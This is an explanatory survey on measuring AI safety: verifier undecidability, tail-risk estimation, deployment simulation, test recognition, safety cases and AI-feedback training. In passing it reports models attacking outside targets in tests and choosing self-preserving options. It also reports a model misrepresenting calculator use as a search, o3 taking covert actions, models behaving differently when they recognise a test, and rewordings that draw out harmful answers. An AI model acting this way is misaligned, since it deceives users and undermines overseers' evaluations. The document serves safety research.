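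The connection is plausible, since the mixture theorem is a theory of how models adapt to a prompt. But a model can adapt in some ways and not in others, just as a new employee can learn procedures from dishonest colleagues without copying their dishonesty. Whether training can separate these kinds of adaptation in language models is an empirical question, and so far models have improved without losing their ability to learn from examples. In AISI's simulations, for instance, the later Claude models attacked outside targets far less often than Mythos 5 did, although this may be partly because they recognised the test.

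### Rice's theorem and the perfect checker

Other results concern whether anyone could check an AI system's behaviour in advance. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others do not. "Never gives a harmful answer" is such a property if someone can define harm precisely.

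*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversarial program to explain why no alignment verifier can be perfect. Suppose a verifier could read any AI system's code and correctly report whether the system is aligned. Someone could then write a system that runs the verifier on its own code, gives a harmful answer if the verdict is "aligned", and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned". The verifier would be wrong either way. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used the halting problem to argue that nobody can build a general test for harmful AI.

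*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to filters that judge a model's inputs or outputs by their meaning. An output may contain a program, and whether that program is harmful depends on what it does when run. No filter can decide this for every program, though a filter can easily check for a forbidden word, because that depends only on the text itself. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real inputs, outputs and memories have limited size, so the theorem "does not technically apply". They still regard it as a guide to why the practical problem is so hard, as the long history of virus detection also suggests.

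*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the most detailed version. In this version, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each program's code and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for allowed programs and another for forbidden ones, and every verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle asks for which rules this evidence could settle every case.

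| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, within a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |

A record of a system's behaviour can show that it has performed a forbidden action, but cannot prove that it never will, because the system could perform the action at the next step. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that tests the even numbers greater than 2 in turn and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem, is true.

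Some safe programs are easy to certify, such as those whose code contains no instruction for the forbidden action. But every correct rulebook misses other safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write a missed program about as long as the rulebook. This program searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A correct rulebook never certifies this program, so the program never performs the action and is safe. Adding the program to the rulebook by hand produces a new rulebook, which misses another safe program.

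A time limit makes all these questions decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. Here too a program can run the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so a gatekeeper that finishes well before the limit is wrong about that program. The proof adapts a standard argument from complexity theory and does not rely on the exponential-time hypothesis.

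### Systems that halt and systems built for proof

Melo and colleagues themselves give the main reply, which is that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs that may run forever, while an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input and then stops. Its inputs also have a maximum length. If an input has L bits, there are at most 2^L inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. The question is therefore decidable for a single answer from a real language model.

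That reply removes the logical obstacle, but verification is still impractical. There are 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens, too many to test, and faster methods of verification cannot yet handle large language models. An agent calls the model repeatedly and may run programs between calls, so the whole process might never stop, even though each call does, unless the developer sets a limit. Melo and colleagues propose that a system must have such a limit to count as aligned.

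More usefully, they point out that developers choose which system to build. No general method can decide for every program whether it halts, but a program that only prints "hello" clearly does. Developers can likewise start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, if a model's output should be a probability, a final step can force any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is then guaranteed to be in that range for every input, and proving this requires no understanding of the model.

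Melo and colleagues extend this to behaviour with a filter. If a judge function rejects an answer, the system returns a default answer that the judge is known to accept, so every answer the system returns satisfies the judge. As they acknowledge, the difficulty then lies in specifying the judge. If it is a reward model, the guarantee covers only answers that score well with that model, including any bad answers it mistakenly scores highly. A short, precise rule would miss most of what people mean by good behaviour.

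Pérez-Acle reaches a similar conclusion for programs. A gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. It may reject other safe programs, so it does not have to classify every program correctly. The verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside an operating system's kernel, already works this way, admitting only programs it can prove safe.

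Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that finiteness helps less than they suggest. Checking one fixed finite system is decidable, but in the worst case it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Certifying a property for all finite systems at once is again undecidable, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita considers this broader question the relevant one, because a general AI might modify itself, and no algorithm can always tell whether a certified system will still be safe after its next change.

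This objection matters less for systems that don't change. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a developer needs a guarantee for that one system, not for all finite systems. An agent that writes its own tools or helps to train its successor does change, and an old certificate may not apply to the new version. But a developer can require a new proof for each change and refuse changes that come without one. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. The system does have to give up some safe improvements that it cannot prove safe, but a developer may accept that loss.

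### Whether a bad prompt exists, can be found, and will occur

There are three separate claims here: that some prompt makes a language model behave badly, that someone can find that prompt, and that it will occur in use. People often conflate them when they cite these theorems as proof that language models will inevitably fail in use.

Suppose a model behaves well unless the prompt contains one particular 50-digit number. A bad prompt exists, but ordinary users will not type the number by accident, and someone guessing at random has almost no chance of finding it. Someone who knows the number can make the model fail at once. The same model's chance of failing therefore depends on what people know and what they send.

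Wolf and colleagues' theorem supports the first claim for models that fit their assumptions. It partly supports the second, because the proof describes how to construct such a prompt. The construction requires access to the bad part of the model. Nobody has that access, but Wolf and colleagues used a substitute for the bad part that was close enough to work on an open model. The undecidability results support neither claim about a given model. They show that no checker can be right about every system, but a system that no checker can certify may still behave well on every prompt.

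None of the theorems establishes the third claim. Wolf and colleagues prove that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the bad part of the mixture will bring out the bad behaviour, but these prompts are text that a badly behaved model would write. Users' prompts come from a different distribution, and the theorem does not show how often the two overlap.

Pérez-Acle's simulations show that the same kind of check can be very reliable on ordinary inputs and useless against an opponent. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, about 1.6% broke the rule against a forbidden action, nearly all of them within a few steps. A test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every violation. Pérez-Acle then wrote a program against each of eight gatekeepers, designed to do the opposite of that gatekeeper's verdict. Seven of the gatekeepers were wrong every time, and only the one that ran the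 program for the whole time limit was always right. Random programs are a poor model of what an AI agent would write, so the percentages do not carry over to agents.

Guarantees about average behaviour still allow rare, serious failures. Even if a theorem guaranteed good behaviour on 99.99% of prompts from the training distribution, one prompt in 10,000 could still produce a disaster. A service that receives a billion such prompts a day could then have up to 100,000 failures a day without violating the guarantee. The actual failure rate has to be measured.

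A determined opponent can also turn the second claim into the third by finding a bad prompt and sharing it. The model then receives a prompt that ordinary users would never have written. Agents are especially exposed because they read web pages, files and messages that other people wrote. Even when the person who assigns the task means well, the agent's prompts can include text from anyone able to put it where the agent will read it.

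## How much can tests show about prompts that were not tested?

If a model passes N tests chosen at random from the prompts its users send, it very probably fails on fewer than 3 in every N of those prompts. This rule of three gives useful limits on common failures, but a model that passes 10,000 tests could still fail on 300,000 of a billion prompts. Researchers can assess somewhat rarer failures by measuring near misses or by making the failures artificially common, and OpenAI has begun replaying real conversations with new models before release. All of these methods need tests that resemble real use, but models can distinguish most ordinary evaluations from real use.

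### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of prompts. Its chance of passing all N independent tests is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when pN equals ln 20, or about 3. A model with a failure rate above 3/N has less than a 5% chance of passing every test, so if a model does pass them all, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 3/N.

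| Clean tests | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures among a billion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

These are upper limits. A model that passes 10,000 tests may never fail, but the developer cannot tell it apart from one that will fail 300,000 times.

The rule holds only if the tests come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. If 1% of users write in Swahili, 10,000 random tests include about 100 Swahili prompts, so the rule can only limit the failure rate in Swahili to 3%. If every test is in English, the rule gives no limit for Swahili. The rule also counts only the failures that the judge notices, so the limit doubles if the judge misses half of them. A developer who trains the model on the prompts it failed needs new prompts for the next round, because passing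 the old ones may reflect only a narrow fix.

### Elicitation probabilities and forecasts

Most tests record one answer per prompt. But language models usually pick their tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce 999 refusals and then a dangerous answer. A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that a sampled answer shows a given behaviour. If that probability is one in 1,000, a test that records one answer will usually miss the behaviour, but a developer can measure the probability by sampling many answers.

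Small probabilities add up. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one of them produces the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For a million prompts with a probability of one in a million each, this is 63%, although none of them looks dangerous by itself.

A few prompts often account for much of the risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore used a small sample of prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability in a large set. They turned each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plotted the scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, gives some reason to expect a nearly straight line among the highest scores. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended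 it.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−8 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−6. The exponent shrinks by a quarter at each step, so the forecast is 10^−4.5 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 10^−3.4, or one in 2,400, for the worst of 100,000.

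Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models from 2024 and their pretrained versions, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000.

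The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, so its errors were usually on the cautious side. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time. But some forecasts were badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, and if that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Ten prompts determine the line, so a forecast depends heavily on which prompts are in the sample.

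For most of these forecasts, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful information anywhere in them. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts based on a bell curve. They accept that a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does in an open-ended task.

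This kind of forecast covers more prompts than were tested, but not new kinds of prompts. The small sample and the large set came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes. A forecast from ordinary chats is therefore no evidence of how a model will behave in its first month with access to a company's payment system.

### The same request 10,000 times

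Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss when it takes only one answer per request. They took 313 plainly worded harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five small open models. The first column of figures shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer when the model answered once, always choosing the most probable token. The second shows the share that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000.

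| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer who tested Llama-3.1-8B once per request would have found it safe on more than 98% of the requests. Small samples can also rank models' safety incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples each.

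Another model judged the answers, and even a very good judge will make some mistakes over so many samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer through these errors alone. Olmo's figure was only 17.9%, so false alarms were probably much rarer than this, unless the judge was more accurate on Olmo's answers than on the others'. The high figures for Llama and Qwen are therefore probably mostly real.

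### Importance sampling and the effect of rewording

Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests produces more than three million answers per model. Importance sampling needs far fewer. The researcher samples from an altered model that often gives harmful answers, then counts each harmful answer in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it.

Suppose the original model gives one harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the altered model gives the same answer with probability 0.5. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 are harmful. Each counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so together they count as 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's probability of giving the harmful answer. If the researcher had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would probably have seen no harmful ones.

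Angell and colleagues made the altered models by shifting the original models' internal activity towards compliance. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models. It can also miss a kind of harmful answer if the original model sometimes gives it but the altered model almost never does, and the estimate will then usually be too low.

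More efficient estimates let Angell and colleagues test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and using no tricks. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. Ordinary sampling could not check the first figure, but it did confirm that the rewrites with high estimates quickly produced harmful answers.

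A developer who has measured a model's behaviour on one prompt very precisely may still know little about its behaviour on a paraphrase. This makes it hard to cover every kind of prompt, since few people would list a prompt and its paraphrase as different kinds.

Estimates from many prompts are more informative than an estimate from any single prompt. Angell and colleagues measured 30% of the 7,725 rewritten requests and used the results to accurately predict how bad the worst prompts among the other 70% would be. However, they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request must have had versions in both groups. The test shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests, but it does not show how well the method would work on new requests.

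### Probabilities too small to sample

A rare failure can also depend on the prompt rather than on chance in the answer. For example, a model might always give the same answer to a given prompt and behave badly on only one prompt in a billion. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) use the term low probability estimation for the task of estimating how often a model's output has some property over a precisely defined distribution of inputs, even when random sampling would almost never find an example.

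The researchers used very small language models of one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as fragments of Python code, and the rare event was the model predicting one particular token next. They measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, then chose tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs.

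One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for input strings that make the token more likely. The other group did not search for such strings. Its best method split the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, on the assumption that the two parts vary independently. Both groups beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

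Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that need no examples, because some inputs are impossible to find. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length, and nobody can find an input that produces a chosen string. But the probability of that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. If a model misbehaved only after a secret password, a search would also fail, but an estimate based on the model's internal activity might succeed.

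A model in use may receive far more prompts than it did in training, and a change in the distribution can make a rare prompt common. Some researchers also worry that a model might detect whether it is still in training and behave well only if it is. To assess worst-case behaviour, Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution that gives every prompt the model could receive in use some probability, then estimating the rate of catastrophic behaviour on it. If each prompt has a probability of at least ε and the true rate is below ε, no prompt causes the catastrophe.

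That would be close to a guarantee, but it is far from achievable. There are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, so some must have a probability of 10^−500 or less, and the experiments went no lower than 10^−9. The proposal also needs a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident.

If the estimate is good, a developer could also train the model to lower the estimated rate. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad prompts and training on them, which developers already do. Methods that work without examples of bad prompts might reduce failures that nobody has found.

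Work in 2026 has improved the methods but has not yet reached this goal. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) again used models of one to four layers. Its method divides a rare event into a series of more common steps, much as a one-in-a-million event can consist of six successive one-in-ten events. This method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's method of recombining internal activity could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer looking for catastrophic failures may prefer that bias and accept more false alarms.

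Other researchers, like Angell and colleagues, estimate how likely rare answers to a fixed prompt are. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a different sampling method, mainly to the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) is aimed at models with agentic capabilities but also keeps the input fixed, to separate the search for rare outputs from the question of which inputs occur.

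In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied their method to commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method needs only a model's answers, and as few as 200 of them. On the commercial models, they measured only one fault, extremely long output. The prompts were token sequences determined by a random draw and a second model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied a lot depending on which second model was used. They present the results as a way to compare models under controlled conditions and warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.

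### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that uses prompts from real users. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. A grader model then counts undesired behaviour in these answers. After release, the company uses the same grader on real conversations to check how accurate the predictions were.

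The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but their predictions for earlier models were retrospective.

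Across all the models, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it correctly in seven (54%), about the same as guessing.

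Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so any method that reflected this would get a high correlation. A fairer comparison is with the assumption that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions were closer to the actual rates than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no better overall. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, and those are the changes a developer most needs to know about before release.

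The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software. Without these differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about a factor of 2.5.

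The change in users' prompts between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 therefore did fairly little to reduce the accuracy of the predictions. This is encouraging evidence about ordinary releases, but neither model added the kind of new ability that changes what people ask for, and Williams and colleagues caution against applying the result to releases that do. Their ChatGPT data also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and developers who build their own products on the models.

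The method can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says it cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that threshold would happen almost 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, which is importance sampling again. This would still miss failures that depend on something absent from all the old conversations.

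Agents are harder to simulate because they depend on outside systems, where an unreleased model's actions could do real harm. OpenAI used a second model to imitate the results of tool calls in about 120,000 programming tasks from its own employees. At first, a third model could usually tell the imitation from the real record. When the second model also had the original code, the original record, past tool results and read-only access to network services, the third model was right only about half the time, which is roughly the rate expected from guessing.

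Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat predictions correctly identified which would behave better. An outside auditor can therefore get a rough idea of a chat model's common failures, though the comparison does not cover agents.

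### How often models recognise tests

Real conversations also have the advantage that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. In separate runs, they had GPT-5.2 search the written reasoning in these records for statements that someone was testing its alignment and for any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

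| Source of the prompts | Called a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics test | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

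The first column of figures is less alarming than it looks, because GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions, and recognising a mathematics competition as a test is no reason to answer dishonestly. The last two columns matter more because they show what the model considered without being asked. In the tests for scheming, it was about 1,500 times as likely as in real use to write that someone was testing its alignment.

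A model's thoughts about being tested can change the result of a test. In the anti-scheming experiments, o3 took more covert actions after researchers removed these thoughts from its reasoning. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, 10,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound on its failure rate only in situations it recognises as tests, and more tests of the same kind do not help.

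Simulated conversations largely avoid this problem for now. The evidence for this depends on what a model can detect when asked and on what it writes in its reasoning. A later model might detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed, or might leave them out of its written reasoning.

### Safety cases in place of proof

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power also have to approve systems they cannot test in every situation, and they often write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, cites the usual definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Unlike a mathematical proof, a safety case can combine test results, knowledge of how the system works and safeguards that limit the damage when it fails.

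On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for working towards safety cases for its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. The company believes structured safety documentation should now be required before such a run continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes aviation's rigour hard to match.

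The documentation should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. For alignment training, OpenAI wants developers to repair environments that reward cheating and to track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Containment means securing the isolated systems in which the model runs and keeping tamper-proof records of its actions. Monitoring must catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

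Combining tests with other safeguards can achieve more than tests alone. Suppose tests show that a model acts dangerously at most 3 times in 10,000, and a monitor stops 99% of those actions. At most 3 in a million would then get through, provided that the monitor works equally well on failures the tests did not include. This is hard to establish, because a kind of failure that the testers did not anticipate may also be one that the monitor was not designed to detect.

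Under the guidelines, people therefore also look for weaknesses in the argument. A member of another team writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI plans to pause every training run the problem affects.

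## How does automated critique bring more prompts into training?

AI systems can write prompts for training, judge a model's answers and rewrite those answers for a small fraction of what people cost. Only writing prompts adds new inputs, but a new prompt is of little use in training without a good answer or a reliable score. AI judging and rewriting provide these for far more prompts than people could read. Developers also use AI systems to find situations where a model fails, then train the model on them.

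### The price of a judgement

In RLHF, the time people have to compare answers limits how many kinds of prompt the training can cover. For each comparison, someone has to read the prompt and both answers, and often check facts. The reward model then scores other answers without human help, but it may score them badly on unfamiliar kinds of task, as Anthropic's did in the honeypots, so new kinds of task may need new comparisons.

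Transcripts of agentic tasks take especially long to read. The 10,000 honeypot transcripts that Kutasov and colleagues first used for training averaged about 3,000 tokens, or about 2,250 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need nine minutes to read one and 1,500 hours to read them all.

AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which used Google's PaLM 2 models, put the cost of one label at $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from an AI. Lambert's figures for 2026 are $1 or more for a human preference, sometimes above $10, and less than a cent for an AI one. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 for a human comparison, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. Its AI comparisons cost about one cent for a helpfulness conversation and two cents for a summary, including writing the prompt and both answers and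 having a judge model vote 32 times. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons of helpfulness or about 98,000 AI ones.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared AI and human data at different budgets by training three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, AI data worked at least as well as human data. Human data did better only at $13,000, for two of the three models on helpfulness and for none on summaries. The gains from AI data levelled off within a few hundred dollars. An AI judge scored the results and may have favoured models trained on AI preferences. The judge agreed with two human readers 66–78% of the time, while the readers agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries.

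### Writing, judging and rewriting

Suppose a developer wants a model to handle refund requests in Swahili, including requests about recalls that never happened. An AI system could write a thousand such requests to widen the range of prompts in training. It could also judge which of two responses is better, or rewrite a poor response into a good one. Judging and rewriting add no new prompts, but they determine what the model learns from the prompts it gets.

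Developers of popular products have far more real prompts than people could label. A cheap AI judge can bring more of these prompts into training by comparing answers to any conversation the developer is allowed to use.

A judge can only choose among answers the model already gives. If the model issues the refunds in all eight attempts, the judge has no good attempt to reward. Rewriting can produce an answer the model would rarely give by itself. Fine-tuning on that answer makes similar ones more common, so reinforcement learning can then reward them.

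### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early Anthropic method that combined all three jobs to train a harmless assistant. Anthropic's researchers started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. They then gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it wrote that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then told it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against it. They repeated the critique and revision four times for each prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the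 revised answers, leaving out the critiques and adding answers to ordinary requests.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model used one of the principles to judge which was less harmful. A reward model learned from these judgements and from human judgements of helpfulness, and the rest of the process was the same as in RLHF. People provided no labels for harmlessness. This approach became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

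| Prompts | Written by people | Written by models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, for revision and comparison | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Ordinary requests | 135,296 | 0 |
| Further harmful requests for reinforcement learning | 0 | 491,142 |
| Further ordinary requests for reinforcement learning | 0 | 474,300 |

Models wrote 86% of these 1.28 million prompts, and 94% of the harmful ones. To get more harmful requests for the revision stage, Bai and colleagues showed a pretrained model a few examples and let it continue. Many of the new requests probably differed from earlier ones more in wording than in kind. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts, so the experiments do not show how much the model-written ones contributed.

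Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". But the human labels came from an earlier project whose workers had often rewarded evasion, while the workers in the new comparison had instructions to prefer answers that explained their objections. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI labels are better than human ones for the same purpose. Still, AI labels are easier to update, because a developer who changes their mind about evasive answers can rewrite a principle and have a model relabel the old prompts, whereas new human labels would require another round of paid work.

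When Bai and colleagues told models to revise their answers without first writing a critique, the results were worse for small models but about the same for large ones.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* compares human and AI labels more evenly. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on AI feedback to those of a supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. With AI feedback, 88% of answers were harmless, compared with 76% with human feedback. But the reward models trained on AI labels predicted human preferences less accurately, at 74.2% on summaries compared with 79.3% for those trained on human labels.

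### AI feedback and rubrics in 2026

Developers now use AI systems to write prompts, respond to them and rank the responses. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude produces conversations where its constitution might be relevant, responses that fit the constitution, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can use all of these to train later Claude models.

Many developers also grade answers with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer that a model can check one at a time. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) divides the criteria into essential, important and optional, and adds pitfalls that an answer should avoid. For the refund task, an essential criterion might be that the model finds no record of the recall, and an important one that it tells the user so. Issuing the refunds anyway would be a pitfall. Each of OpenAI's conversations for training beneficial traits came with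 such criteria.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also grades the answers, using rubrics for tasks that a program cannot check. Reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading, and this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) also find rubric-like criteria in the training of the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, although the developers have published only some of the details.

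Rubrics let people prepare grading criteria once per prompt instead of judging every answer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small experiment with 402 prompts, each with about seven criteria prepared by experts. A model with four billion parameters trained for 50 steps, writing eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step, or 12,800 answers in all. A judge model graded them for about $12, or a tenth of a cent per answer. On prompts held back from training, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81.

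Lambert describes systems in which people still judge the hardest cases and an AI judges the rest. He recommends that developers start with AI feedback, but expects most large projects to add human feedback eventually. Simply splitting a budget between human and AI feedback may not help. Banerjee and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture nearly always did worse than models trained on the better source alone, though they did not test giving people the hard cases.

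### How Anthropic made its advice data

Kutasov and colleagues used AI systems to write both the prompts and the answers for their advice data, in which Claude helps users who face ethical dilemmas. The main pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
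3. Have Claude draft a prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt.
5. Generate an answer, with temporary instructions that encourage Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude review the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

The first four steps create new inputs and the last two create good answers to them. The researchers left out steps 4 and 6 in turn and measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on the honeypots after training on the resulting data.

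| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| All six steps | about 1% |
| Without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Without rewriting the answers | 19% |

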